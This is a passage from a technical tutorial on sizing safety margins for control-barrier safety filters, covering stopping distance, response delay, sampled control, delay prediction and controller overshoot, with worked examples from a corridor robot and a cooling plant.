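$$\Delta T = (r - u_{\max})\,t^* + \tau u_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-t^*/\tau}\right).$$

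At the peak, $1 - e^{-t^*/\tau} = r/u_{\max}$, so the last term equals $\tau r$. Substituting $t^*$ then gives the further rise:

$$\Delta T = \tau\left[r + (u_{\max} - r)\ln\left(1 - \frac{r}{u_{\max}}\right)\right].$$

For $r = 0.5$ °C/min, $u_{\max} = 1$ °C/min and $\tau = 4$ min, the temperature rises by another 0.61 °C. The rise grows quickly with the heating rate:

| Heating rate $r$ (°C/min) | Further rise (°C) | Time to the peak (min) |
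|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.61 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.68 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 3.78 | 18.4 |

As $r$ approaches $u_{\max}$, the logarithmic term vanishes and the rise approaches $\tau u_{\max}$, which is 4 °C here, while the time to the peak grows without limit. A margin of 4 °C would therefore cover every heating rate below $u_{\max}$. Above $u_{\max}$, no margin is large enough, because the plant cannot keep up with the heating even at full power and the temperature never peaks. If the worst-case heating rate is close to $u_{\max}$, the designer needs a larger plant more than a larger margin.

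For small $r$, the formula reduces to approximately

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{r^2}{2\,(u_{\max}/\tau)},$$

which is the stopping distance again. The heating rate takes the place of speed, and $u_{\max}/\tau$, the rate at which cooling first builds up, takes the place of braking strength. At 0.5 °C/min this approximation gives 0.5 °C, so it is too low by almost a fifth.

The result also depends on what the plant is doing when it receives the correction order. If it is already cooling at a quarter of its capacity, the same calculation gives a further rise of only 0.19 °C. If the reaction produces more heat as it gets hotter, the temperature would rise further than the formula gives, because $r$ would grow during the wait.

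### Simulating the correction

Most machines have no formula of this kind, but a designer can simulate the correction instead. The simulation requires a backup controller and a small *base set*, a group of states in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the corridor robot, the base set could be every position inside the corridor at zero speed. From each state of interest, the designer simulates the backup controller for a fixed time $T$. The state passes if the simulated path never crosses the limit and ends in the base set, and all the states that pass form the *backup set*. (Terms vary: some papers call the small set the backup set.)

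The smallest distance to the limit along the simulated path can serve as a barrier function, together with a check that the path ends in the base set. Freire and Nicotra (2025) call this distance a dynamic safety margin in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy*. Chen and colleagues show that the method gives exactly $d - v^2/(2b)$ for a point mass with full braking as its backup controller.

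The path has to end in the base set because a simulation doesn't show what happens after it ends. If the designer simulated the corridor robot for only 0.3 s, it would travel 0.21 m and still be moving at 0.4 m/s. Without this requirement, a robot 0.22 m from the wall would pass, although it needs 0.25 m to stop. With it, a 0.3 s simulation rejects every state at top speed, even in the middle of the corridor, and the simulation must run for at least 0.5 s to accept any of them. Longer simulations can only enlarge the set of accepted states, but they take more computation.

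Finding a suitable base set and controller is often the hard part. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, study a car braking while its left and right wheels are on surfaces with different friction. Braking each wheel as hard as possible slows the car fastest but also produces the strongest turning force, which can spin the car. The obvious backup controller, full braking, may therefore be unsafe. They note that earlier work mostly relied on physical intuition and didn't always verify that the controller keeps the system in its base set. Their method chooses a base set small enough that the controller never reaches the actuators' limits inside it.

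Outside the base set, the backup controller needs no such proof, since the simulation rejects any state from which it fails, so a designer can train it by reinforcement learning. In Rabiee and Safari (2023), *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the filter starts with hand-designed backup controllers and adds a learned one. It treats a state as safe if any of these controllers can recover from it. A poor learned controller therefore does not shrink the original safe set, and the region open to exploration grows as the controller improves. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, with no safety violations during training.

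The choice of backup controller can change the size of the set considerably. On a lane-keeping task, Yun and colleagues' learned backup produced a set about 40 percent larger than a hand-designed one did. With the learned backup, the quadrotor could recover from 69.3 percent of states near the ceiling, up from 35.5 percent. A different backup cannot enlarge the set for the corridor robot, because no controller can stop it in less than the full-braking distance.

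A backup set leaves out states from which the backup controller would fail but another manoeuvre would succeed. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s in a narrow hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway moved at 3 m/s. The backup controller sent the robot to a side pocket. Two filters that required an immediate or nearly immediate retreat kept sending it back there, and it never reached its goal. With a third filter, which also considered switching to the backup later, the main controller stayed in charge on 87.5 percent of steps and the robot reached its goal.

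The basic method also assumes that nothing disturbs the simulated path. Chen and colleagues say that it handles deliberately hostile disturbances poorly, and in their aircraft example they assume that the other plane holds its course. The basic method also doesn't account for motion between the points where the software checks the path. Rabiee and Safari cover this by tightening the set by half the time between checks multiplied by the fastest rate at which the distance can change. If that rate is 1 m/s and the software checks every 0.02 s, the set is tightened by 1 cm.

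### Computing the largest safe set

*Reachability analysis* considers every possible command, so it doesn't require choosing a backup controller. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game between two players. The controller tries to keep the system away from the limit, while the disturbance, which can base each move on the controller's current command, tries to push it across. The calculation works backwards in time from the forbidden states to find all states from which the disturbance can force a violation within the chosen period. The remaining states form the largest set that is safe for that period, and the calculation also supplies the command that keeps the system in it.

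The usual method stores a value for every point on a grid that covers all the state variables. With 31 points per variable, the corridor robot's position and speed towards the wall need 961 points. Four variables need about 920,000, six need almost 900 million, and the ten variables of Yun and colleagues' quadrotor would need about 800 trillion. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) put the practical limit at six variables.

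Faster hardware has reduced the running time more than it has raised this limit on the number of variables. Chen and colleagues reported 37.3 seconds for a three-variable car model in 2021. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a different three-variable problem in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor. A four-variable problem with the grid of 31 points per variable took 16 milliseconds. These speeds make it possible to recompute the set while the robot moves, for example when the wind changes. A margin set before training could be calculated over several hours, so the number of variables matters much more than speed.

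Simulation scales better. According to Yun and colleagues, simulating one path and its sensitivity to the starting state takes computation proportional to $Nn^3$ for $N$ time steps and $n$ state variables. Chen and colleagues' filter needed about 5 milliseconds for this on a quadrotor model with 16 variables, and another 28 milliseconds to choose the command. These figures are for one state, so a designer who wants a single margin for a large machine still has to decide which starting states to simulate, and could miss the worst one.

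Neural networks can approximate the reachability calculation for larger systems, but they introduce errors. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that the resulting sets have no formal guarantee. Jang and Xiao prove that, without disturbances, a function that satisfies the reachability equation almost everywhere can overstate safety but never understates it. The usual training method trains for this condition, which is a reason to expect errors on the dangerous side. Jang and Xiao instead train a network to label as many states safe as it can, while penalising labels that might be too optimistic. This brought collisions close to zero on a simulated car, but the network can still misclassify a state. A margin taken from a learned set therefore needs an extra allowance or an independent check, such as simulating a backup controller from the states on the set's edge.

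When the dynamics are as simple as the corridor robot's, the stopping-distance formula is sufficient, and reachability analysis and backup-controller simulation only confirm it. For up to about four variables, reachability analysis is practical and shows how much larger a backup controller's margin is than necessary. Beyond six, simulating a backup controller is usually the realistic choice, but a worse controller requires a larger margin.

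### Fixed and speed-dependent margins

The designer can fix the margin at the stopping distance from top speed or recalculate it from the current speed. For the corridor robot, a fixed margin of 0.25 m on each side leaves 1.5 m of the 2 m corridor. The robot can then never work within 0.25 m of a wall, even at walking-frame speeds, where it could stop within millimetres. A threshold based only on position also triggers when the robot is driving parallel to the wall or away from it.

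A speed-dependent margin of $v^2/(2b)$ removes these restrictions. It is about 6 cm at 0.5 m/s and zero when the robot is at rest. This is equivalent to a speed limit that depends on the distance $d$ to the wall, $v \le \sqrt{2bd}$. The robot may approach at 0.63 m/s when it is 10 cm from the wall and at 0.2 m/s when it is 1 cm away. The rover with three zones and speed caps used a coarse version of this limit. In the cooling plant, the margin would instead depend on the heating rate, and would be 0.14 °C at 0.25 °C/min compared with 1.61 °C at 0.75 °C/min.

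The fixed margin needs no speed measurement, but it relies on the top speed being correct. If the robot reached 1.2 m/s, as it might on a slope, it would need 0.36 m to stop and would run 11 cm past the wall. A speed-dependent margin adjusts to the higher speed but relies on an accurate speed reading. If the sensor shows 0.9 m/s when the robot is moving at 1 m/s, the margin is almost 5 cm too small.

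The fixed margin also gives a slow robot spare room that can absorb other errors. At 0.5 m/s, almost 19 of the 25 cm are unused, which might hide a delay or brakes weaker than the model assumes. A speed-dependent margin removes this spare room, so the designer has to add allowances for the other terms at every speed.

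## Response time: what happens before the correction acts

With a response time of 0.15 s, the corridor robot covers 0.15 m at 1 m/s before it begins to brake. The stopping distance adds 0.25 m, so the robot needs 0.40 m in all.

Delay also matters for quantities that change slowly. In the cooling plant, a temperature sensor that lags by one minute adds 0.5 °C to the required margin when the temperature is rising at 0.5 °C/min. That is almost as much as the temperature rises after cooling starts (0.61 °C).

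### Where the 0.15 seconds go

Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, divide response time into sensory, feedback and actuation delays. They put the total at milliseconds in robots, a few tenths of a second in automated vehicles, and days in models of epidemics. In a digital controller the feedback delay has two parts with different causes, waiting and computing. The corridor robot's 0.15 s could break down like this:

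| Part | Longest time | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.04 s | Move a target suddenly and time how long the new reading takes to reach the software |
| Waiting for the next control step | 0.05 s | Take the control period |
| Computing | 0.02 s | Log the duration of every step under full load and keep the longest |
| Actuator delay | 0.04 s | Send a braking command and time how long an accelerometer takes to register it |

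A reading that arrives just after a control step has begun must wait a whole period, although the average wait is half a period. The actuator delay ends when the brakes begin to act. If their force then builds up gradually, as the cooling did in the plant, that build-up counts as inertia, and including it here as well would count it twice. Timing the whole chain at once, from a sudden obstacle to the first deceleration, also catches delays that nobody listed, such as a buffer in a camera driver. The test needs many repetitions because a single run may have a short wait.

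The margin has to cover the longest response, because one late correction is enough to cause a collision. If the designer used the corridor robot's average response time, say 0.10 s, the margin would be 5 cm too small on the slowest steps. At 20 steps per second, training runs 72,000 steps an hour, so a delay that occurs once in 10,000 steps occurs about seven times an hour. Slow steps may also happen at dangerous moments, because a filter that solves an optimisation problem can take longer when several limits matter at once.

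Papers seldom report maximum computing times. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) gives medians and 95th percentiles for a filter that runs every 50 ms. Across two simulated robots and two methods, the medians range from 1.86 to 9.16 ms and the 95th percentiles from 4.54 to 13.36 ms. These times are well under 50 ms, but one step in 20 takes longer than the 95th percentile, which at this rate is about one step every second.

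Some delays have no natural maximum. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, notes that delays on real networks vary at random and that some messages never arrive. A timeout can impose a maximum by making the motor controller brake by itself if no new command arrives within a set time. The designer then uses that time as the worst-case communication delay.

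*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures how much delay a given state tolerates under a shield, which is a safety filter for systems with discrete states and actions. It treats safety as a game in which observations may arrive late, and defines the controllability of a state as the longest delay at which the state still counts as safe. A corridor robot moving at 1 m/s toward a wall 0.45 m away has 0.20 m to spare beyond its stopping distance, so it tolerates a delay of 0.2 s.

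### When the robot is still accelerating

Below top speed, the policy may be accelerating towards the wall when the safeguard triggers, and it can continue to do so until the correction acts. With speed $v$, response time $t$ and acceleration $a$, the robot travels

$$vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

during the delay. It then has to brake from the higher speed $v + at$, so with braking strength $b$ the total distance is

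$$D = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}.$$

For the corridor robot, $a$ and $b$ are both 2 m/s², and it can gain 0.3 m/s during the 0.15 s delay. The formula holds if the robot is moving at 0.7 m/s or less when the delay begins. Above that speed, it reaches its maximum of 1 m/s before the delay ends.

| Speed at the trigger (m/s) | Travel during the delay (m) | Speed when braking starts (m/s) | Total distance (m) | Total if the speed stayed constant during the delay (m) |
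|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.8 | 0.258 | 0.138 |
| 0.7 | 0.128 | 1.0 | 0.378 | 0.228 |
| 1.0 | 0.150 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Adding $vt$ to the stopping distance gives the right margin at top speed but one that is 15 cm too short at 0.7 m/s. This mistake affects only margins that depend on speed, since a fixed margin of 0.40 m covers every row. For a robot at rest, the delay raises a speed-dependent margin from zero to 4.5 cm, because the policy can reach 0.3 m/s before the brakes respond.

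### The same rule for cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this calculation for the distance between two cars in one lane. Their model, developed at the company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In its worst case the front car suddenly brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car accelerates at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ for the response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder. If the rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the smallest safe distance is

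$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+,$$

where the bracket with the plus sign turns a negative result into zero. The first three terms are the corridor robot's formula. The last subtracts the front car's own stopping distance.

The formula compares only the two cars' total stopping distances. This is enough because the model assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. After their speeds become equal, the rear car is faster, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

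Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle the parameters, so the values in this example are only illustrative. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the response time is 0.5 s. The rear car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and will brake at 4 m/s² at least, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 = 40.4 \text{ m}.$$

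With no response time the distance would be 25 m, so a response time of half a second adds 15.4 m. Only 10 m of this is travel at constant speed. Nearly all the rest comes from starting to brake at 21 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the model, stresses that the response time $\rho$ is a maximum and that the rear car may behave arbitrarily during it. The rule therefore suits a learned policy, because nobody can predict its next command.

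Setting the margin for the worst case can make it much larger. If a rare slow response raised $\rho$ to 1 s, the car would have to keep 56.5 m at all times. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that allowing for worst-case variability in the model can greatly restrict what a vehicle may do, and that in some situations it cannot guarantee safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the front car's $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. In the example the distance would grow to 65.4 m. For the corridor robot this assumption is correct, because a wall does stand still.

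### Control in discrete steps

A digital controller holds each command until the next step, so a command that satisfies the barrier condition when issued may violate it a few hundredths of a second later, while it still applies. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) points out a similar gap in conditions that apply only to the sampled states, since the system can briefly cross the limit between two samples.

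Suppose the corridor robot is 0.5 mm from the wall, moving towards it at 0.05 m/s and accelerating away from it at 2 m/s². After one 0.05 s step, it is again 0.5 mm from the wall, so both samples show a safe distance. But halfway through the step it was 0.6 mm closer, so it touched the wall. This excursion is tiny, but it grows with the square of the step's duration. With a step of 0.5 s and an initial speed of 0.5 m/s, it would be 6.25 cm.

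Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, calculate how much a filter has to tighten its condition to rule this out. If the controller could react continuously, the condition would be $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. At each sample $k$, with a period of $T$ seconds between samples, the filter instead requires

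$$\dot h(x_k, u_k) \ge -\alpha(h(x_k)) + \nu,$$

where $u_k$ is the command that the controller will hold. (In their paper negative values of $h$ are safe, so the signs here are the other way round.) They call the extra amount $\nu$ the *controller margin*. It is a condition margin, stated per second.

Their *physical margin* $\delta$ is the largest value of $h$ at which the tightened condition prevents $h$ from falling, so $\alpha(\delta) = \nu$. If $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ for some constant $\kappa$, then $\delta = \nu/\kappa$, which is the same conversion as $\rho/\eta$. When $h$ is a distance, the physical margin is a distance margin.

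### From exponential to quadratic

The required $\nu$ depends on how tightly one can bound the change in the condition during a period. The oldest bound that Breeden and colleagues consider is

$$\nu = \frac{l_1\Delta}{l_2}\left(e^{l_2T} - 1\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the fastest rate at which the state can change, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ describe how sharply the terms of the condition vary with the state. Breeden and colleagues explain that the exponential appears because the older proof treats the last sample as the solution of a dynamical system. The sample is in fact a constant, so the state can be at most $T\Delta$ away from it, and using this fact makes the bound linear in the period, $\nu = l_1T\Delta$.

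Their best result uses the second derivative of $h$. Let $M$ be the fastest rate at which $\dot h$ can fall while the controller holds a command. At a time $\tau$ after the sample,

$$h(t_k+\tau) \ge h(x_k) + \dot h(x_k,u_k)\,\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}M\tau^2.$$

The filter now requires $\dot h \ge -\frac{\eta}{T}h + \frac{1}{2}TM$, where $\eta$ is again the fraction of $h$ that one step may use up. Inserting this gives

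$$h(t_k+\tau) \ge \left(1 - \frac{\eta\tau}{T}\right)h(x_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}M\tau(T-\tau).$$

Neither term can be negative between one sample and the next, so $h$ stays at or above zero throughout the step. The controller margin $\frac{1}{2}TM$ is still linear in $T$. But here $\kappa = \eta/T$, so the physical margin is

$$\delta = \frac{MT^2}{2\eta},$$

and halving the period reduces it to a quarter. The same choice of $\kappa$ would not help the linear bound, because $l_1$ would then grow as the period shrinks. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) uses a similar second-order expansion for higher-order barriers.

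For the corridor robot's barrier $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, the worst held command is full acceleration towards the wall, which gives $M = 4$ m/s². With a period of 0.05 s, the physical margin is 5 mm for $\eta = 1$ and 2.5 cm for $\eta = 0.2$.

With $\eta = 1$ and the robot driving at 1 m/s, the filter begins to intervene when $h$ falls below 5.5 cm, which is the 5 cm the robot covers in one step plus the 5 mm margin. The filter therefore already accounts for the delay until the next control step, and a designer who uses it should leave those 0.05 s out of the response time. If a threshold simply switches to a backup controller, nothing accounts for that delay, and the designer should use the full 0.15 s.

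Very close to the limit, there may be no command that satisfies the tightened condition. Full braking holds this $h$ constant but cannot raise it, so once $h$ is below 5 mm the filter has no solution. Breeden and colleagues prove that a solution always exists if the actuators can satisfy the continuous condition with $m$ to spare everywhere and the period is short enough, in particular no longer than $2m/M$. Singletary, Chen and Ames handle the equivalent situation in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) by switching to the backup controller, which keeps the system safe. For the corridor robot, that means braking fully.

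### When the proof costs more than the physics

Breeden and colleagues compared the bounds on two simulated systems. One is a unicycle, a simple vehicle that drives and turns, which must get around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The other is a spacecraft that must turn an instrument without pointing it at the sun. The table gives the smallest physical margin each bound permits, in the units of each system's barrier. The "reachable states" row shows the bound based on the largest change in the condition over all states the system could reach within one period.

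| Bound | Unicycle, $T=0.1$ | $T=0.01$ | $T=0.001$ | Spacecraft, $T=0.1$ | $T=0.01$ | $T=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 | 9.8 | 0.23 | 0.021 |
| Linear | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Reachable states | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 | 0.81 | 0.082 | 0.0082 |
| Quadratic | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The unicycle moves in the same way in every row. At $T = 0.1$ its margin falls from 1.2 × 10⁴² to 0.54 and then to 0.013 only because the bound gets tighter. Someone who relied on the exponential bound might conclude that the unicycle needs a controller a hundred times faster, when a tighter bound would be enough.

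The figure of 0.54 is optimistic, because reaching it would take an extremely steep $\alpha$. In the simulations, which used $\alpha(h) = h$ for the older bounds, the linear bound required a margin of about 570, and the unicycle turned away from its target. Breeden and colleagues also tested the unicycle in a passage 0.3 units wide. It got through with the quadratic bound but had to stop with the best of the other bounds.

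*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* uses the margin $\frac{1}{2}TM$ in its filter, with a period of 0.05 s. The paper computed the barrier for a simulated car from an exact reformulation of the car's equations, and again from approximations with bounds on their error. The car had to pass an obstacle with a radius of 0.1 m on 500 routes, and it stayed safe with both versions. With the exact version, it reached its goal every time, and its median closest distance to the obstacle was about 1 mm. With the approximate version, it reached its goal on only 92 routes, and the median was 31 cm. The 1 mm is not a target for real machines, because the simulation had no model error and the paper found $M$ by numerical search, without proving it.

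A proof that a margin is sufficient doesn't show that a smaller one would fail, so a margin derived from a theorem is worth comparing with a rough physical estimate, such as the distance the machine covers in one control period. If the theorem's margin is a hundred times larger, the designer should look for a tighter bound before giving up the space.

Tighter bounds can take longer to compute. Each of these bounds has a global form, which uses the worst value over the whole safe set, and a local form, which uses only the states within reach of the current one. Breeden and colleagues calculated each global margin in less than a minute, which is needed only once, before training. Local margins have to be recalculated at every step. On the spacecraft, this took 45 to 71 ms of each 100 ms period, and the designer would have to add that time to the response time.

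### Acting on the predicted state

Instead of reserving space for everything that might happen during the delay, the software can calculate what will happen. The commands that will act during the next $\tau$ seconds are already on their way, so the software knows them. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, store these commands and run the model forward from the latest measurement:

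$$x_p(t) = x(t) + \int_0^{\tau} f\big(x(t+s),\, u(t+s-\tau)\big)\,ds,$$

where $f$ is the model of the system and $u$ the stored command. The result $x_p(t)$ is the state in which a command sent now will take effect, and the filter checks the barrier condition there. If the prediction is exact, the predicted state responds to new commands without delay, so a filter designed for a system without delay works again. When the measurement is old as well, the prediction has to start from the time of the measurement.

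Singletary and colleagues explain why this method needs less space than the usual approach, which makes the filter safe for every delay within some range. Covering the whole range makes the filter more cautious and the barrier harder to compute, even though the delay of a real system is fairly easy to identify.

For the corridor robot, the saving depends on its speed and pending commands. If it drives towards the wall at a steady 0.5 m/s, a safeguard without prediction needs a 26 cm margin to cover the possibility that the policy has just commanded full acceleration. A safeguard with prediction uses the pending commands, which only hold the speed, so it needs 14 cm plus the small allowance for the control steps. At top speed, both need 40 cm because the robot travels 15 cm before its brakes respond, with or without prediction. Prediction therefore doesn't reduce a fixed margin sized for top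 speed.

The designer still has to set an allowance in advance for errors in the prediction. Kiss and colleagues show the importance of prediction in a simulation of adaptive cruise control with a delay of 1.2 s. A car with a target speed of 24 m/s started at 20 m/s, 105 m behind another car driving at a constant 14 m/s. A filter that ignored the delay braked too late and violated both the safe following distance and the limit on acceleration. With an exact prediction, the following car kept to both limits and behaved like a car without delay.

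They then gave the predictor a delay of 0.6 s, half the true value. At the initial closing speed of 6 m/s, this error alone changes the predicted gap by about 3.6 m. The car violated the safe distance again until they added a term to the condition to cover prediction error. The term is largest near the limit and shrinks further inside the safe set, so it hardly affects the car while the gap is wide. If the term is at least as large as the effect of the error, the car never violates the limit. If the effect is larger, the car may go beyond the limit, but only by a bounded amount that grows with the error.

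For the corridor robot, each 0.01 s of error in the delay shifts the predicted position by up to 1 cm, so a delay that varies between 0.10 and 0.15 s could cause an error of 5 cm. One remedy is to hold back early commands so that every command acts exactly 0.15 s after the measurement. This slows the average response but makes the delay constant. Model errors also accumulate over the delay, so prediction works best when the delay is short.

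Prediction is harder when the limit moves, because stored commands determine the robot's own motion but not that of a person or another vehicle. Molnar and colleagues therefore assume known bounds on the error in the predicted surroundings, and tighten the condition to cover the worst case. In one of their simulations, a Segway had to pass under a moving obstacle. Without delay it leaned back to go under, but with delay it first reversed to make room and then leaned forward.

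The filter predicts from its list of earlier commands, so the list must contain the commands actually sent to the motors, including the filter's own corrections, rather than the ones the policy proposed. The filter cannot change commands sent before it was switched on, so Kiss and colleagues have to assume that these are safe. In training, this is easy to ensure by starting every episode at rest, away from the walls.

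Delay also affects how the policy learns. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the current state and action are enough to predict what is likely to happen next. With a delay, the outcome also depends on earlier commands that have not yet taken effect. According to Alves Neto, training that ignores this often converges slowly and leads to oscillation and unsafe exploration. The most direct remedy is to include recent commands in the policy's input, though a longer history slows learning.

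## Overshoot: how far the correcting controller passes its target

Many backup controllers steer the machine to a *hold point*, where it can wait safely, rather than only braking. Suppose the corridor robot is standing still and its backup controller moves it to a hold point 0.3 m closer to the wall. With a damping ratio of 0.6, the robot goes 2.8 cm past the hold point before it turns back, so it would hit the wall if the hold point were only 2 cm from the wall.

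This figure comes from the standard second-order model, in which the controller sets the acceleration to

$$\ddot x = \omega^2\,(x_{\text{hold}} - x) - 2\zeta\omega\,\dot x.$$

The first term pulls the robot towards the hold point and the second resists its motion. The natural frequency $\omega$ determines how fast the robot responds, and $\zeta$ is the damping ratio. For a robot that starts from rest, the overshoot as a fraction of the move is

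$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right), \qquad 0 < \zeta < 1.$$

With $\zeta = 0.6$, the exponent is $-2.36$ and $p$ is 9.5 percent. The formula doesn't include the natural frequency, so a faster controller with the same $\zeta$ overshoots by the same fraction but reaches its peak sooner.

| Damping ratio | Overshoot | Overshoot on a 0.3 m move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 0.158 m |
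| 0.4 | 25% | 0.076 m |
| 0.6 | 9.5% | 0.028 m |
| 0.8 | 1.5% | 0.005 m |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 |

The formula applies only when the robot starts from rest. If the same controller, with a natural frequency of 2.6 rad/s, takes over 0.3 m before the hold point while the robot is driving towards it at 1 m/s, the robot passes the hold point by 0.083 m, three times as far as from rest. The designer can have the robot brake to a halt before the controller takes over, so that the stopping distance covers the braking and the formula covers the motion after it. Otherwise, the whole distance to the turning point, 0.38 m here, replaces both terms.

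### Measuring overshoot on a real controller

To measure overshoot, an engineer can command a move to a hold point well away from any wall, record the position, and divide the distance past the target by the length of the move. The formula also works in reverse: a measured fraction $p$ gives the damping ratio

$$\zeta = \frac{-\ln p}{\sqrt{\pi^2 + (\ln p)^2}}.$$

This ratio helps predict other moves only if the machine behaves like the second-order model. The overshoot increases with a heavier load or a move that demands more than the actuators can deliver, both of which are common.

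A heavier load lowers the damping ratio. If the controller's force is $k_p$ times the remaining distance minus $k_d$ times the speed, a robot of mass $m$ has

$$\zeta = \frac{k_d}{2\sqrt{k_p m}}.$$

Doubling the mass without retuning the controller lowers the damping ratio $\zeta$ from 0.6 to 0.42 and raises the overshoot from 9.5 to 23 percent. On a 0.3 m move, the robot then goes 6.9 cm past its target.

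Saturation occurs when the controller commands more than the actuators can deliver. A fast controller with $\omega = 10$ rad/s and the same damping ratio of 0.6 commands 30 m/s² at the start of a 0.3 m move, but the corridor robot can manage only 2 m/s². The robot therefore speeds up for longer than the model assumes, then cannot brake as hard as the controller commands. It passes the hold point by 9.4 cm instead of 2.8 cm. A test with a 2 cm move would not reveal this, because the commanded acceleration would never exceed 2 m/s² and the overshoot would be the textbook 9.5 percent.

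Controllers that add up past errors to remove a steady offset can overshoot even further. The sum keeps growing while the actuators are saturated, and it takes time to shrink after the robot passes its target. The test therefore has to include the heaviest load, the longest move and the weakest battery the robot will have in training, and the designer should use the largest overshoot measured.

### Tracking a safe velocity

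Many robots split the work between two layers. A filter calculates a *safe velocity*, and a separate controller, often one the manufacturer built in, makes the motors follow it. For the corridor robot the filter could require

$$v_s \le \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v_s$ the safe velocity towards it, and $\alpha$ the rate at which the robot may approach the limit. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the robot may drive at 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m away and at 0.2 m/s when it is 10 cm away. The filter needs no model of the motors or the robot's mass, but it is safe only if the real velocity follows $v_s$ closely enough.

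Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, worked out how closely. Let $e = v - v_s$ be the tracking error, and suppose that it shrinks at a rate $\lambda$, so that $|e(t)| \le |e_0|e^{-\lambda t}$. The distance then obeys

$$\dot d = -v_s - e \ge -\alpha d - |e_0|e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Solving this for a starting distance $d_0$ gives

$$d(t) \ge \left(d_0 - \frac{|e_0|}{\lambda-\alpha}\right)e^{-\alpha t} + \frac{|e_0|}{\lambda-\alpha}\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

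If $\lambda > \alpha$, the second term is positive, and the first is non-negative as long as

$$d_0 \ge \frac{|e_0|}{\lambda - \alpha}.$$

If $\lambda \le \alpha$, the bound eventually becomes negative for every starting distance, so no gap is large enough to guarantee safety. The controller has to correct its error faster than the filter lets the robot approach the wall.

For an initial error of 0.5 m/s and $\lambda = 5$ per second, the required gap depends on $\alpha$ as follows:

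| $\alpha$ (per second) | Starting gap | Speed allowed 10 cm from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 2 | 0.17 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 3 | 0.25 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 4 | 0.50 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 5 or more | no guarantee | |

The robot needs this gap only at the moment the filter takes over. Afterwards it can get arbitrarily close to the wall, because the error shrinks faster than the distance does. A large $\alpha$ lets the robot work faster near the wall but requires the filter to take over earlier. Molnar and colleagues suggest starting with $\alpha$ near zero and raising it gradually.

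The result assumes that the motors can deliver the tracking rate, which the corridor robot's motors cannot do here. With $\alpha = 2$, a gap of 16.7 cm and an error of 0.5 m/s, the robot is moving at 0.83 m/s. Keeping to the assumed rate would require braking at about 4.2 m/s², more than twice the robot's maximum. Even at full braking, the robot needs 17.4 cm to stop, so it would hit the wall. A tracking rate measured on small errors may not hold for large ones, and the gap should never be smaller than the stopping distance.

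Load also affects the gap. Molnar and colleagues calculate $\lambda$ as the controller's smallest gain divided by the robot's largest inertia, so doubling the inertia halves $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda$ would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the gap would grow from 0.17 m to 1 m, which is the distance from the centre of the corridor to the wall.

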